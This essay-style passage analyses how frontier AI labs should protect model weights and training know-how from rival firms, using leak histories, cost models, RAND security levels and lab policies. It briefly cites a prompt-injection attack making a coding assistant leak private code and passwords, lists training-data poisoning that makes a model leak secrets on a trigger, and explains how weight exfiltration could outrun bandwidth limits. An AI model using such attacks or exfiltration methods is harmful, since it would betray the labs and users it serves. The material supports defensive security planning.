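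Stealing weights would be a poor gamble for most struggling AI companies. To benefit, the company would need chips and customers quickly, and it could download an open-weight model instead. Bankruptcy would not protect its founders or engineers from prison. A struggling company's best hope is often that a larger one will buy it or hire its team, and the larger firm would want to know where the model came from. The risk of theft is greater from a small firm in a permissive jurisdiction, where the founders might escape prosecution.

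### Firms that work with a state

A firm may not have to organise the theft itself if a government wants the same model. An intelligence agency can mount a far larger operation than a corporate espionage team and pass the weights to a favoured company, which the government may then protect from lawsuits at home. In that case the company spends almost nothing on the theft and faces little legal risk at home, so the third premise no longer holds.

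A government may also want to steal weights for reasons other than profit. The Cipher Brief argues that China could use stolen internal models to find software flaws and strengthen its military, which already uses American open-weight models. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner was most worried that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research and use it to catch up with the United States, even from far behind.

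The firm could also buy the weights from a broker. In February 2026, the US government sanctioned a Russian broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, over secrets stolen from an American company. His company, which trades as Operation Zero, deals in ways of breaking into software, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Banerjee suggests that a state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, though he doubts one would be worth that much.

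The argument covers only legitimate competitors, which excludes firms acting for a government, so a theft by such a firm wouldn't refute it. But a lab can't easily tell which kind of rival it faces, because the same company may sell openly in dozens of countries and still receive help from its government.

### What people did with leaked weights

Three leaks show what happened when firms could use a competitor's weights without stealing them. The leak from NovelAI, a small company that sells writing and image tools, was unusual because it began with a break-in. In October 2022, attackers got into the company's code repositories and published its source code and the weights of its image model. NovelAI had made that model by fine-tuning the open-weight model Stable Diffusion on anime pictures.

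Hobbyists were running NovelAI's model within days of the leak. They blended it with other models and published the results under new names, and some small image services offered these blends. There is no public evidence that a large competitor sold the leaked model. Small operators with little to lose were evidently willing to use it, as one would expect from the failing-firm case.

In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA for anyone to download, about a week after Meta had offered them to approved researchers under a licence that banned commercial use. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops, but several companies that wanted to sell a similar model chose to rebuild one. In April the start-up Together and its partners announced RedPajama, which recreated LLaMA's training data of about 1.2 trillion tokens from the description in Meta's paper. In May another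 start-up, MosaicML, released MPT-7B, which it had trained from scratch for about $200,000 and licensed for commercial use.

These companies could have downloaded the leaked file, but they paid to train models that their customers could use legally. This supports the claim that legitimate competitors prefer know-how to weights. However, Meta had already published much of the know-how, and a small model was cheap to train. The choice would be harder for a firm if training cost a billion dollars and the method were secret.

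The third leak was Miqu, an internal Mistral model that appeared in January 2024. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called it an old model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Instead of demanding its removal, he commented on the download page that the poster "might consider attribution". This suggests that Mistral thought the model had little commercial value left.

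Later, in July 2025, a member of the US government's cost-cutting team accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, Delaney and Acharya report. An outsider could have queried the models but not copied their weights.

All three weight leaks were public, so a firm that sold a leaked model would have had no exclusive advantage and would have expected people to recognise it. Outsiders would not know, however, if a firm had used one privately. The leaks therefore support the argument that rivals would avoid selling stolen models openly, but they provide very little evidence about internal use.

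### A rule for choosing between weights and know-how

The counterexamples can be compared by asking what a firm would gain from each kind of theft and what it would risk:

net gain = V − C − p × L

V is what the stolen material is worth beyond the best lawful substitute. C is the cost of stealing and adapting the material, p is the chance of exposure, and L is the loss if the theft is exposed. A firm that cares only about money would take the weights if their net gain is positive and larger than the net gain from know-how.

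The examples below use these assumptions:

- Stealing and adapting the weights costs $20 million, and know-how costs $10 million.
- The chance of exposure for know-how is 5 per cent, because its use is hard to prove.
- The know-how is a training recipe four months ahead of the firm's own. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the recipe saves $293 million on the US firm's $1 billion run and $88 million on the foreign firm's $300 million run.
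- Exposure costs the US firm $3 billion, including lost customers. The foreign firm loses $100 million if it sells only at home and $650 million, about what Hytera owes, if it also sells abroad.
- The stolen model brings in $400 million if the firm sells it openly. Private use of a model already on sale is worth $100 million, the four months of fees calculated earlier.
- The twofold and fivefold internal models give the firm two and 14 extra months of research. On the same eight-month trend, these would save $159 million and $703 million on a $1 billion run.

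Most of these numbers are guesses, so the comparison between rows matters more than any one result. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Firm and use of the weights | V | p | L | Net gain, weights | Net gain, know-how | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed US firm, open sale | 400 | 60% | 3,000 | −1,420 | 133 | Know-how |
| Foreign firm, sale at home only | 400 | 60% | 100 | 320 | 73 | Weights |
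| Foreign firm, sales at home and abroad | 400 | 60% | 650 | −10 | 46 | Know-how |
| Listed US firm, private use of a model on sale | 100 | 10% | 3,000 | −220 | 133 | Know-how |
| Listed US firm, private use of a twofold internal model | 159 | 10% | 3,000 | −161 | 133 | Know-how |
| Listed US firm, private use of a fivefold internal model | 703 | 10% | 3,000 | 383 | 133 | Weights |

The foreign firm prefers to steal the weights if getting caught would cost it less than about $550 million, a threshold below Hytera's bill. A Chinese lab with a large business in Europe or the United States therefore has a reason to leave a competitor's weights alone, though it would lose some of that reason if sanctions or trade barriers shut it out of those markets.

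Secrecy alone wouldn't lead the US firm to take the weights. Cutting the chance of exposure from 60 to 10 per cent still leaves an expected loss of $300 million, which is more than a model already on sale is worth in private use. The firm would take the weights only if the copy were worth more than about $450 million. On these assumptions, the copy would have to give the firm about seven extra months' worth of research. To do that in six months of use, it would have to make researchers about 2.2 times as productive as they were with their existing tools.

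The value of the internal models is especially uncertain. A stolen model could be worth more if it kept saving money on later training runs. But researchers who write code faster still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so a fivefold gain in their work might produce a much smaller gain in methods. The rule also counts exposure only as a loss to the company, although the executive who approves the theft could go to prison. A listed firm has a better option than either theft, since it can hire people who know much of the recipe with almost no risk of a $3 billion loss.

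### Would secret use stay secret?

The 10 per cent chance of exposure may seem too high for a model that no outsider can test. The danger comes from people inside the firm. Suppose each person who knows about the theft has a 1 per cent chance each year of exposing it, whether through a grudge, a careless remark or a deal with prosecutors. If n people know for t years and act independently, then

p = 1 − 0.99^(n × t)

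The 10 per cent chance of exposure in the table assumes that ten people know about the theft for one year. With fifty people, the chance rises to about 40 per cent over one year and 78 per cent over three. On these numbers, even the fivefold model is no longer the better choice once more than about 20 people know for a year, or seven know for three years. The longer period is realistic because the risk continues after the file is deleted. Under the DTSA, the owner has three years to sue from the time it discovers the theft or should have discovered it.

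The number of people who must know about the theft depends on how the firm uses the model. Someone has to obtain the weights, write code to run them and find the chips. The researchers who use the model could believe that the firm had trained it, but staff at an AI lab would normally expect to know which colleagues had trained such a good model. The model might also name its real maker in its answers until engineers trained it not to.

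Regular use by a whole research staff would take a lot of hardware. If running the model costs a quarter of the list price, the 500 researchers in the earlier example would use $300,000 of computing a day. At $3 an hour per chip, that is more than 4,000 chips running day and night. Emberson found rapid growth in researchers' use of agents (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*), so the need might also grow quickly. A large lab could hide 4,000 chips among its other work more easily than a small one, but the people who allocate them would still want to know what they were for. Using the model as a teacher for a few weeks would be much easier to conceal.

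Hytera's history gives some support to both sides. One of the seven employees charged pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to cooperate, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). But Motorola didn't sue until more than a decade after the first thefts, even though Hytera was openly selling the radios. This suggests that people don't always talk, or don't talk to someone who can act on it.

AI researchers may be worse at keeping secrets. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that thousands of people at the labs had access to important secrets and that staff discussed them at parties in San Francisco. Such talk would help a rival collect know-how, but it would also make a stolen model harder to hide. He thought only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough. Even if a firm let only dozens of people know about a theft, that number would still be near or above the point at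 which the fivefold model stops being worth the risk.

A cloud company that already hosts the lab's models could probably keep the group smallest. Anthropic also trains models on Amazon's and Google's hardware, so some unreleased weights may be on machines those companies control. But both own stakes in Anthropic, so they would be stealing from a business whose success makes them money.

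## What should a lab defend against corporate rivals, and how?

To protect itself from legitimate competitors, a lab should put most of its extra effort into the people, documents and suppliers that carry its know-how. It still needs strong protection for its weights, because states, criminals and other kinds of rival may want them. The two tasks need different measures, because a limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a weights file for months but can't stop an engineer from describing a method in conversation.

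### What each rival would want

The table lists the likely aim and route for each kind of rival and asset. These are judgements based on the incentives and incidents described so far, and a rival could combine several routes.

| Asset | Legitimate competitor | Firm in a permissive jurisdiction | State-backed firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a released model | Aim: the model's abilities. Route: paid access, sometimes distillation | Aim: a product to sell at home. Route: distillation through resellers, hacking, a bribed employee | Aim: unrestricted use, including military use. Route: a copy from an intelligence agency |
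| Weights of an unreleased model | Aim: faster research, if the model is far ahead. Route: an insider, or machines it already hosts | Aim: a private teacher for its own model. Route: hacking, a bribed employee | Aim: catching up in AI research. Route: state hackers, an agent on the lab's staff |
| Training recipes | Aim: cheaper training. Route: hiring, interviews, talk at conferences | Aim: the same. Route: recruits who bring files, hacked code repositories | Aim: an independent AI industry. Route: pressure on staff, hacking, surveillance |
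| Data practices | Aim: better filters and mixtures. Route: hiring, shared data suppliers | Aim: the same. Route: recruits, suppliers with weak security | Aim: the same. Route: hacked suppliers and document stores |
| Roadmaps | Aim: well-timed purchases and launches. Route: gossip, recruits, shared suppliers | Aim: knowing which methods to copy. Route: hacked office software | Aim: planning national investment. Route: bugged rooms, intercepted messages |

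Many of the ways a legitimate competitor can acquire a lab's know-how are lawful, or become unlawful only if someone passes on a secret. A lab can't stop a competitor from offering its researchers jobs the way it can block a hacker's connection.

Labs can easily overlook the suppliers they share with rivals. A company that writes practice tasks for one lab learns which abilities that lab is trying to improve, and may also work for a competitor. After Meta bought 49 per cent of the data supplier Scale AI in June 2025, OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with Scale.

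### Why defences for weights do not cover know-how

A defender can exploit the size of a weights file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits (10⁸ bits) per second, copying it out takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A lab can make copying model weights much slower by limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes early limits of this kind. The company hopes eventually to set them low enough that it would detect a thief before the copy was complete, even if the thief had already taken over much of its network.

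A server that generates text needs very little outgoing capacity. One that produces 5,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends only 20 kilobytes a second to customers. The table compares transfer times at a limit of 20 kilobytes a second with times at 100 megabits a second. The sizes of the code and notes are rough estimates.

| What leaves the lab | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 20 kilobytes per second |
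|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 19 months |
| Half a million lines of code | 20 megabytes | 1.6 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 2,000 pages of notes | 6 megabytes | 0.5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| One page of notes | 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | 0.15 seconds |
| A spoken idea | None | Never touches the network | Never touches the network |

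A thief who controlled 100 servers could cut the 19 months to about six days by sending a different part of the file from each, and compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve that time. A lab therefore has to monitor the total data leaving its network as well as the data leaving each server. It also has to stop people from walking out with a drive. Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but no practical limit would stop someone from sending out a page of notes.

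Other defences for weights don't carry over well to know-how either. At RAND's second security level for weights (WSL2), a lab keeps them only on servers, never on laptops. Anthropic requires employees who need access to its weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Most staff can do their jobs without touching the weights, but a researcher can't ask for permission every time she thinks about a training recipe. The recipe also exists in several forms, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief could copy the code, steal the documentation or get the developers talking.

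### How know-how gets out

For their RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts judged which attacks each of RAND's five levels of attacker could carry out, and how well different measures would stop them. The researchers then compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed defences were too weak or needlessly strong.

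The study lists 44 attack routes. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are specific to algorithmic insights:

- watching or listening from outside a building, for example with a telescope or a directional microphone
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- former employees who take their knowledge with them
- elicitation, which means steering an innocent-looking conversation towards secrets
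- corrupting a model's training data so that the model later leaks information when it receives a trigger

The first three matter mainly for know-how, since a few seconds' view of a whiteboard may be enough to reveal it. They matter little for weights, because a terabyte of data is too much to photograph.

The experts worried most about attacks through people. Researchers like to discuss their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampered open-source software, which means a competitor would not need an elite team.

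These ratings are opinions, not counts of real attacks. Most participants were security specialists, including three experts in human intelligence, who might be expected to take that threat seriously. The list also includes seduction, extortion and armed break-ins, which a publicly traded company is very unlikely to attempt. For legitimate competitors, the experts' concern about people applies mainly to recruitment and careless talk.

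A lab's own AI tools can also expose know-how. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may show employees code they aren't allowed to open themselves. In 2025, security researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and passwords from private repositories. Labs that give agents broad access for convenience may undo the restrictions they place on staff.

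### RAND's five levels of protection

Each of RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) is designed to stop attackers at the level with the same number. Each ISL includes the measures from the ISLs below it and builds on the corresponding security level for weights. The table lists the main measures each ISL adds. RAND describes the costs but gives no dollar estimates.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions | Cost to the lab |
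|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on important devices and networks; private AI systems for internal tests | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Access according to role, need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, staff training, exit procedures | Low |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups, insiders, industrial espionage organisations | Formal compartments, monitoring for insider threats, no personal devices for research, document tracking | Noticeable limits on daily work |
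| ISL4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated networks, a separate encryption key for each compartment, two-person access, travel rules, soundproof rooms | A major change in how the lab works |
| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, no remote work, possibly living on site | Severe limits on research, years of preparation and probably government help |

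A lab worried mainly about corporate rivals should aim for ISL3. At this level, it labels documents by sensitivity, watermarks them and tracks who opens them. It blocks USB drives and restricts copying and screenshots. Its software flags behaviour that is unusual for a given employee, such as an engineer downloading a repository unrelated to their job. The lab also screens new hires and puts departing staff through strict exit checks.

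These measures would probably catch much of the file copying in the known cases. At xAI, monitoring at ISL3 might have raised an alarm on the day Xuechen Li allegedly copied files, instead of after he had left. It would have done much less to limit what he could say in an interview.

RAND says defence contractors and other security-conscious companies already work with ISL3-style constraints. But a lab needs time to screen staff, check suppliers and fit out secure offices, so it should start with ISL2, which is cheap and closes the gaps that any rival could use.

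### How compartments work

A *compartment* is a body of information that only named people may see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the main defence for know-how, because a lab can't lock all of it in one place. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary lab whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the compute a model needs. Dr Chen, who is on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

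Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it to her laptop. At ISL1, the messages and devices are more secure, but any employee can still open the training team's files. At ISL2, the head of the training team sends Chen a summary that answers her question without revealing the recipe.

At ISL3, the two teams' compartments have codewords, lists of authorised people and separate confidentiality agreements. A researcher cleared for the recipe writes the summary and sends it through a channel that logs the transfer. A monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged material before. A thief who takes over Chen's account gets only a description of how data affects the recipe.

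ISL4 adds a second approval and a hidden mark that would identify Chen's copy if it leaked. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it between buildings on removable media.

Compartments work best against a thief with one insider. They are less effective against a competitor that hires openly. Suppose a lab divides its methods equally among eight compartments and each researcher knows one of them. A competitor that hires n researchers at random would learn the contents of, on average,

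8 × (1 − (7/8)ⁿ) compartments

If a lab divides its know-how into eight compartments and each researcher knows one, a competitor that hires at random would learn one compartment from one recruit, about four from five, and about six from ten. A competitor that chose its recruits carefully could cover all eight with eight people. In practice, researchers also move between teams and remember earlier work, so the protection would be even weaker.

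A lab needs other measures for staff who might leave. It can pay them enough to stay, and use exit interviews to remind those who do leave which subjects remain confidential. It can also write to the new employer naming those subjects in general terms. That would make it harder for the employer to argue, as OpenAI successfully did against xAI, that it had no reason to recognise a secret. Access lists and signed agreements would also help the lab show a court that it had taken reasonable measures to keep its secrets.

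The lab also has to choose which know-how to compartmentalize. RAND leaves this to the lab but suggests considering how long an insight will stay valuable, how easily others could apply it and whether outsiders can see it in the product. By those tests, a record of failed experiments is a good candidate, because it can stay useful for a long time and customers never see it.

### What the labs say they do

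Anthropic has published the most detail about its security, nearly all of it about weights. When it activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it named "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers the standard should stop. It had introduced more than 100 new controls, and 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related jobs. The standard covered only the weights, and Anthropic said its wider security programme dealt with other intellectual property.

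The standard also left out sophisticated insiders, Anthropic's term for employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. These are the people a competitor would most want to bribe. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly affected the risk it worried about most, that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model to make weapons. That reasoning makes sense for preventing a catastrophe, but it doesn't address commercial theft, which requires only one insider.

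It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers executives at the cloud companies that host Claude, whom *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* identified as a threat. If they count as insiders because they control the machines, the standard doesn't require defending against them.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), which took effect on 8 July, no longer names corporate espionage teams. The company promises in it to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so dropping the phrase doesn't show that it has weakened its defences. But outsiders can no longer point to a commitment that mentions corporate rivals.

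Anthropic's clearest published statement about know-how dates from October 2024, when it described non-binding plans to restrict employees' access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run) and to monitor access to other valuable secrets. The plans also included planting fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeping its offices for listening devices.

When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a newer goal of keeping central records of all important AI development and having AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could expose an employee who was collecting secrets from several teams. But the records would need very strong protection, since a rival that gained access to them would find many of the lab's recipes and much of its roadmap in one place.

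OpenAI seems to have gone further in restricting know-how. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which draws on a *Financial Times* report, the company had begun "tenting" projects, including the reasoning model o1, so that only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans, cut some systems off from outside networks and blocked internet connections unless staff had approved them.

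The company reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected of learning from ChatGPT's answers. Tents and fingerprint scans wouldn't prevent distillation, which uses a public service, but they would help protect methods such as those behind o1. A recorder in a meeting room, like the one OpenAI found in September 2026, could still pick up a conversation between people who were all inside the tent.

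Google has made similar public commitments on weights. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers twelve companies. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, calls for stronger protection against the theft of weights as models become more dangerous. Like Anthropic's policy, the framework is about severe harm to the public, so Google may protect its recipes and roadmaps even though the framework doesn't mention them.

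### What public rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering. It doesn't require them to explain how they protect training recipes or business plans. Anthropic says its framework for complying with the law covers how it protects its weights.

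SB 53 does protect know-how in one respect. A developer may remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, as long as it describes what it removed and why. This provision means the law doesn't force a lab to disclose those secrets, but it doesn't require the lab to keep competitors out.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and firms can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) has drafted a sample framework that combines the code's requirements with those of SB 53. It reads the code as requiring companies to describe how they will meet its commitments on reducing risk. The security commitment covers unauthorised access to a model and its theft. The detailed measures concentrate on unreleased weights, although defences against insiders and hackers would also protect some know-how. A recital in the AI Act mentions securing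 algorithms and datasets, but as a way to protect the model.

The code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for preventing public harm, because stealing the weaker model would give a criminal no new capabilities. But it wouldn't make sense as a rule against corporate espionage, since a lab might have trained the weaker model with a valuable secret method.

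Public rules probably emphasise weights because a stolen model can harm people who have no connection with the lab. When a competitor steals a recipe, the lab usually bears most of the loss, and it can sue. The public may gain if efficient methods spread and models become cheaper. Weights are also easier to regulate than know-how, since an inspector can check where a file is stored and who can open it.

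The distinction isn't perfect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some insights could make dangerous abilities easier to obtain. A cheap method for improving an open-weight model's knowledge of weapons might be more dangerous if stolen than an ordinary chatbot's weights, but rules that cover only weights wouldn't protect it.

### Why weights still need strong protection

It would be a serious mistake for a lab to spend less on protecting its weights because it is also protecting its know-how. States, criminals and terrorists don't fear lawsuits as legitimate competitors do, and even a listed company might steal an unreleased model that would greatly speed up its research. The strongest security measures take years to prepare, so a lab that waited until it had such a model would start too late.

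RAND's framework requires a lab to reach a suitable security level for its weights before adding measures to protect its insights. The lab can still choose a different level for each. For example, it might protect its weights against leading intelligence agencies (WSL4) and its insights only against individual hackers (ISL2).

According to Anthropic's policy, if a credible system of safety rules bound the whole industry, companies within it "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". No such system exists yet. The statement also covers only catastrophic harm, so even under those rules a lab would have commercial reasons to protect its weights from competitors.

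### What secrecy costs

Labs can also make the opposite mistake and overlook the expense and disruption of secrecy. RAND's experts broadly agreed that the strictest measures are effective and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the disruption. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered soundproofed and shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity specialists thought them unnecessary or poor value. Only one of the 20 participants specialised in AI research, so the study may have missed some of the drawbacks that researchers would notice.

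SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's tents made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*, though access later became more flexible.

A simple calculation shows when such a slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a competitor in methods, and a leak would wipe out the whole lead. New security measures cut the chance of a leak over the next year from 50 to 30 per cent. On average they save

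(0.5 − 0.3) × 4 = 0.8 months of lead

If the measures slow the lab's research by 5 per cent, the lab loses 0.6 months of progress over the year, so they are just worth having. At 10 per cent it loses 1.2 months and is worse off. The probabilities are invented, but a lab could use the same reasoning with its own estimates. It would usually find that strict compartments are justified for a few very valuable secrets but not for most daily research.

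Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab is safe. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, but may remove trade secrets such as details of its training methods. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the complete reports. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some of the information was sensitive and needed tighter control as the company grew. Fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

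A lab can reduce this drawback by giving independent reviewers access under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic promises such a review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewers see nearly everything. They may publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as the model's architecture, cost or size. Under RAND's ISL4, a lab would also review employees' publications and set rules for their social media. Those rules would need care, because an employee who wants to warn the public about a dangerous model may need to reveal something the company would rather keep secret.
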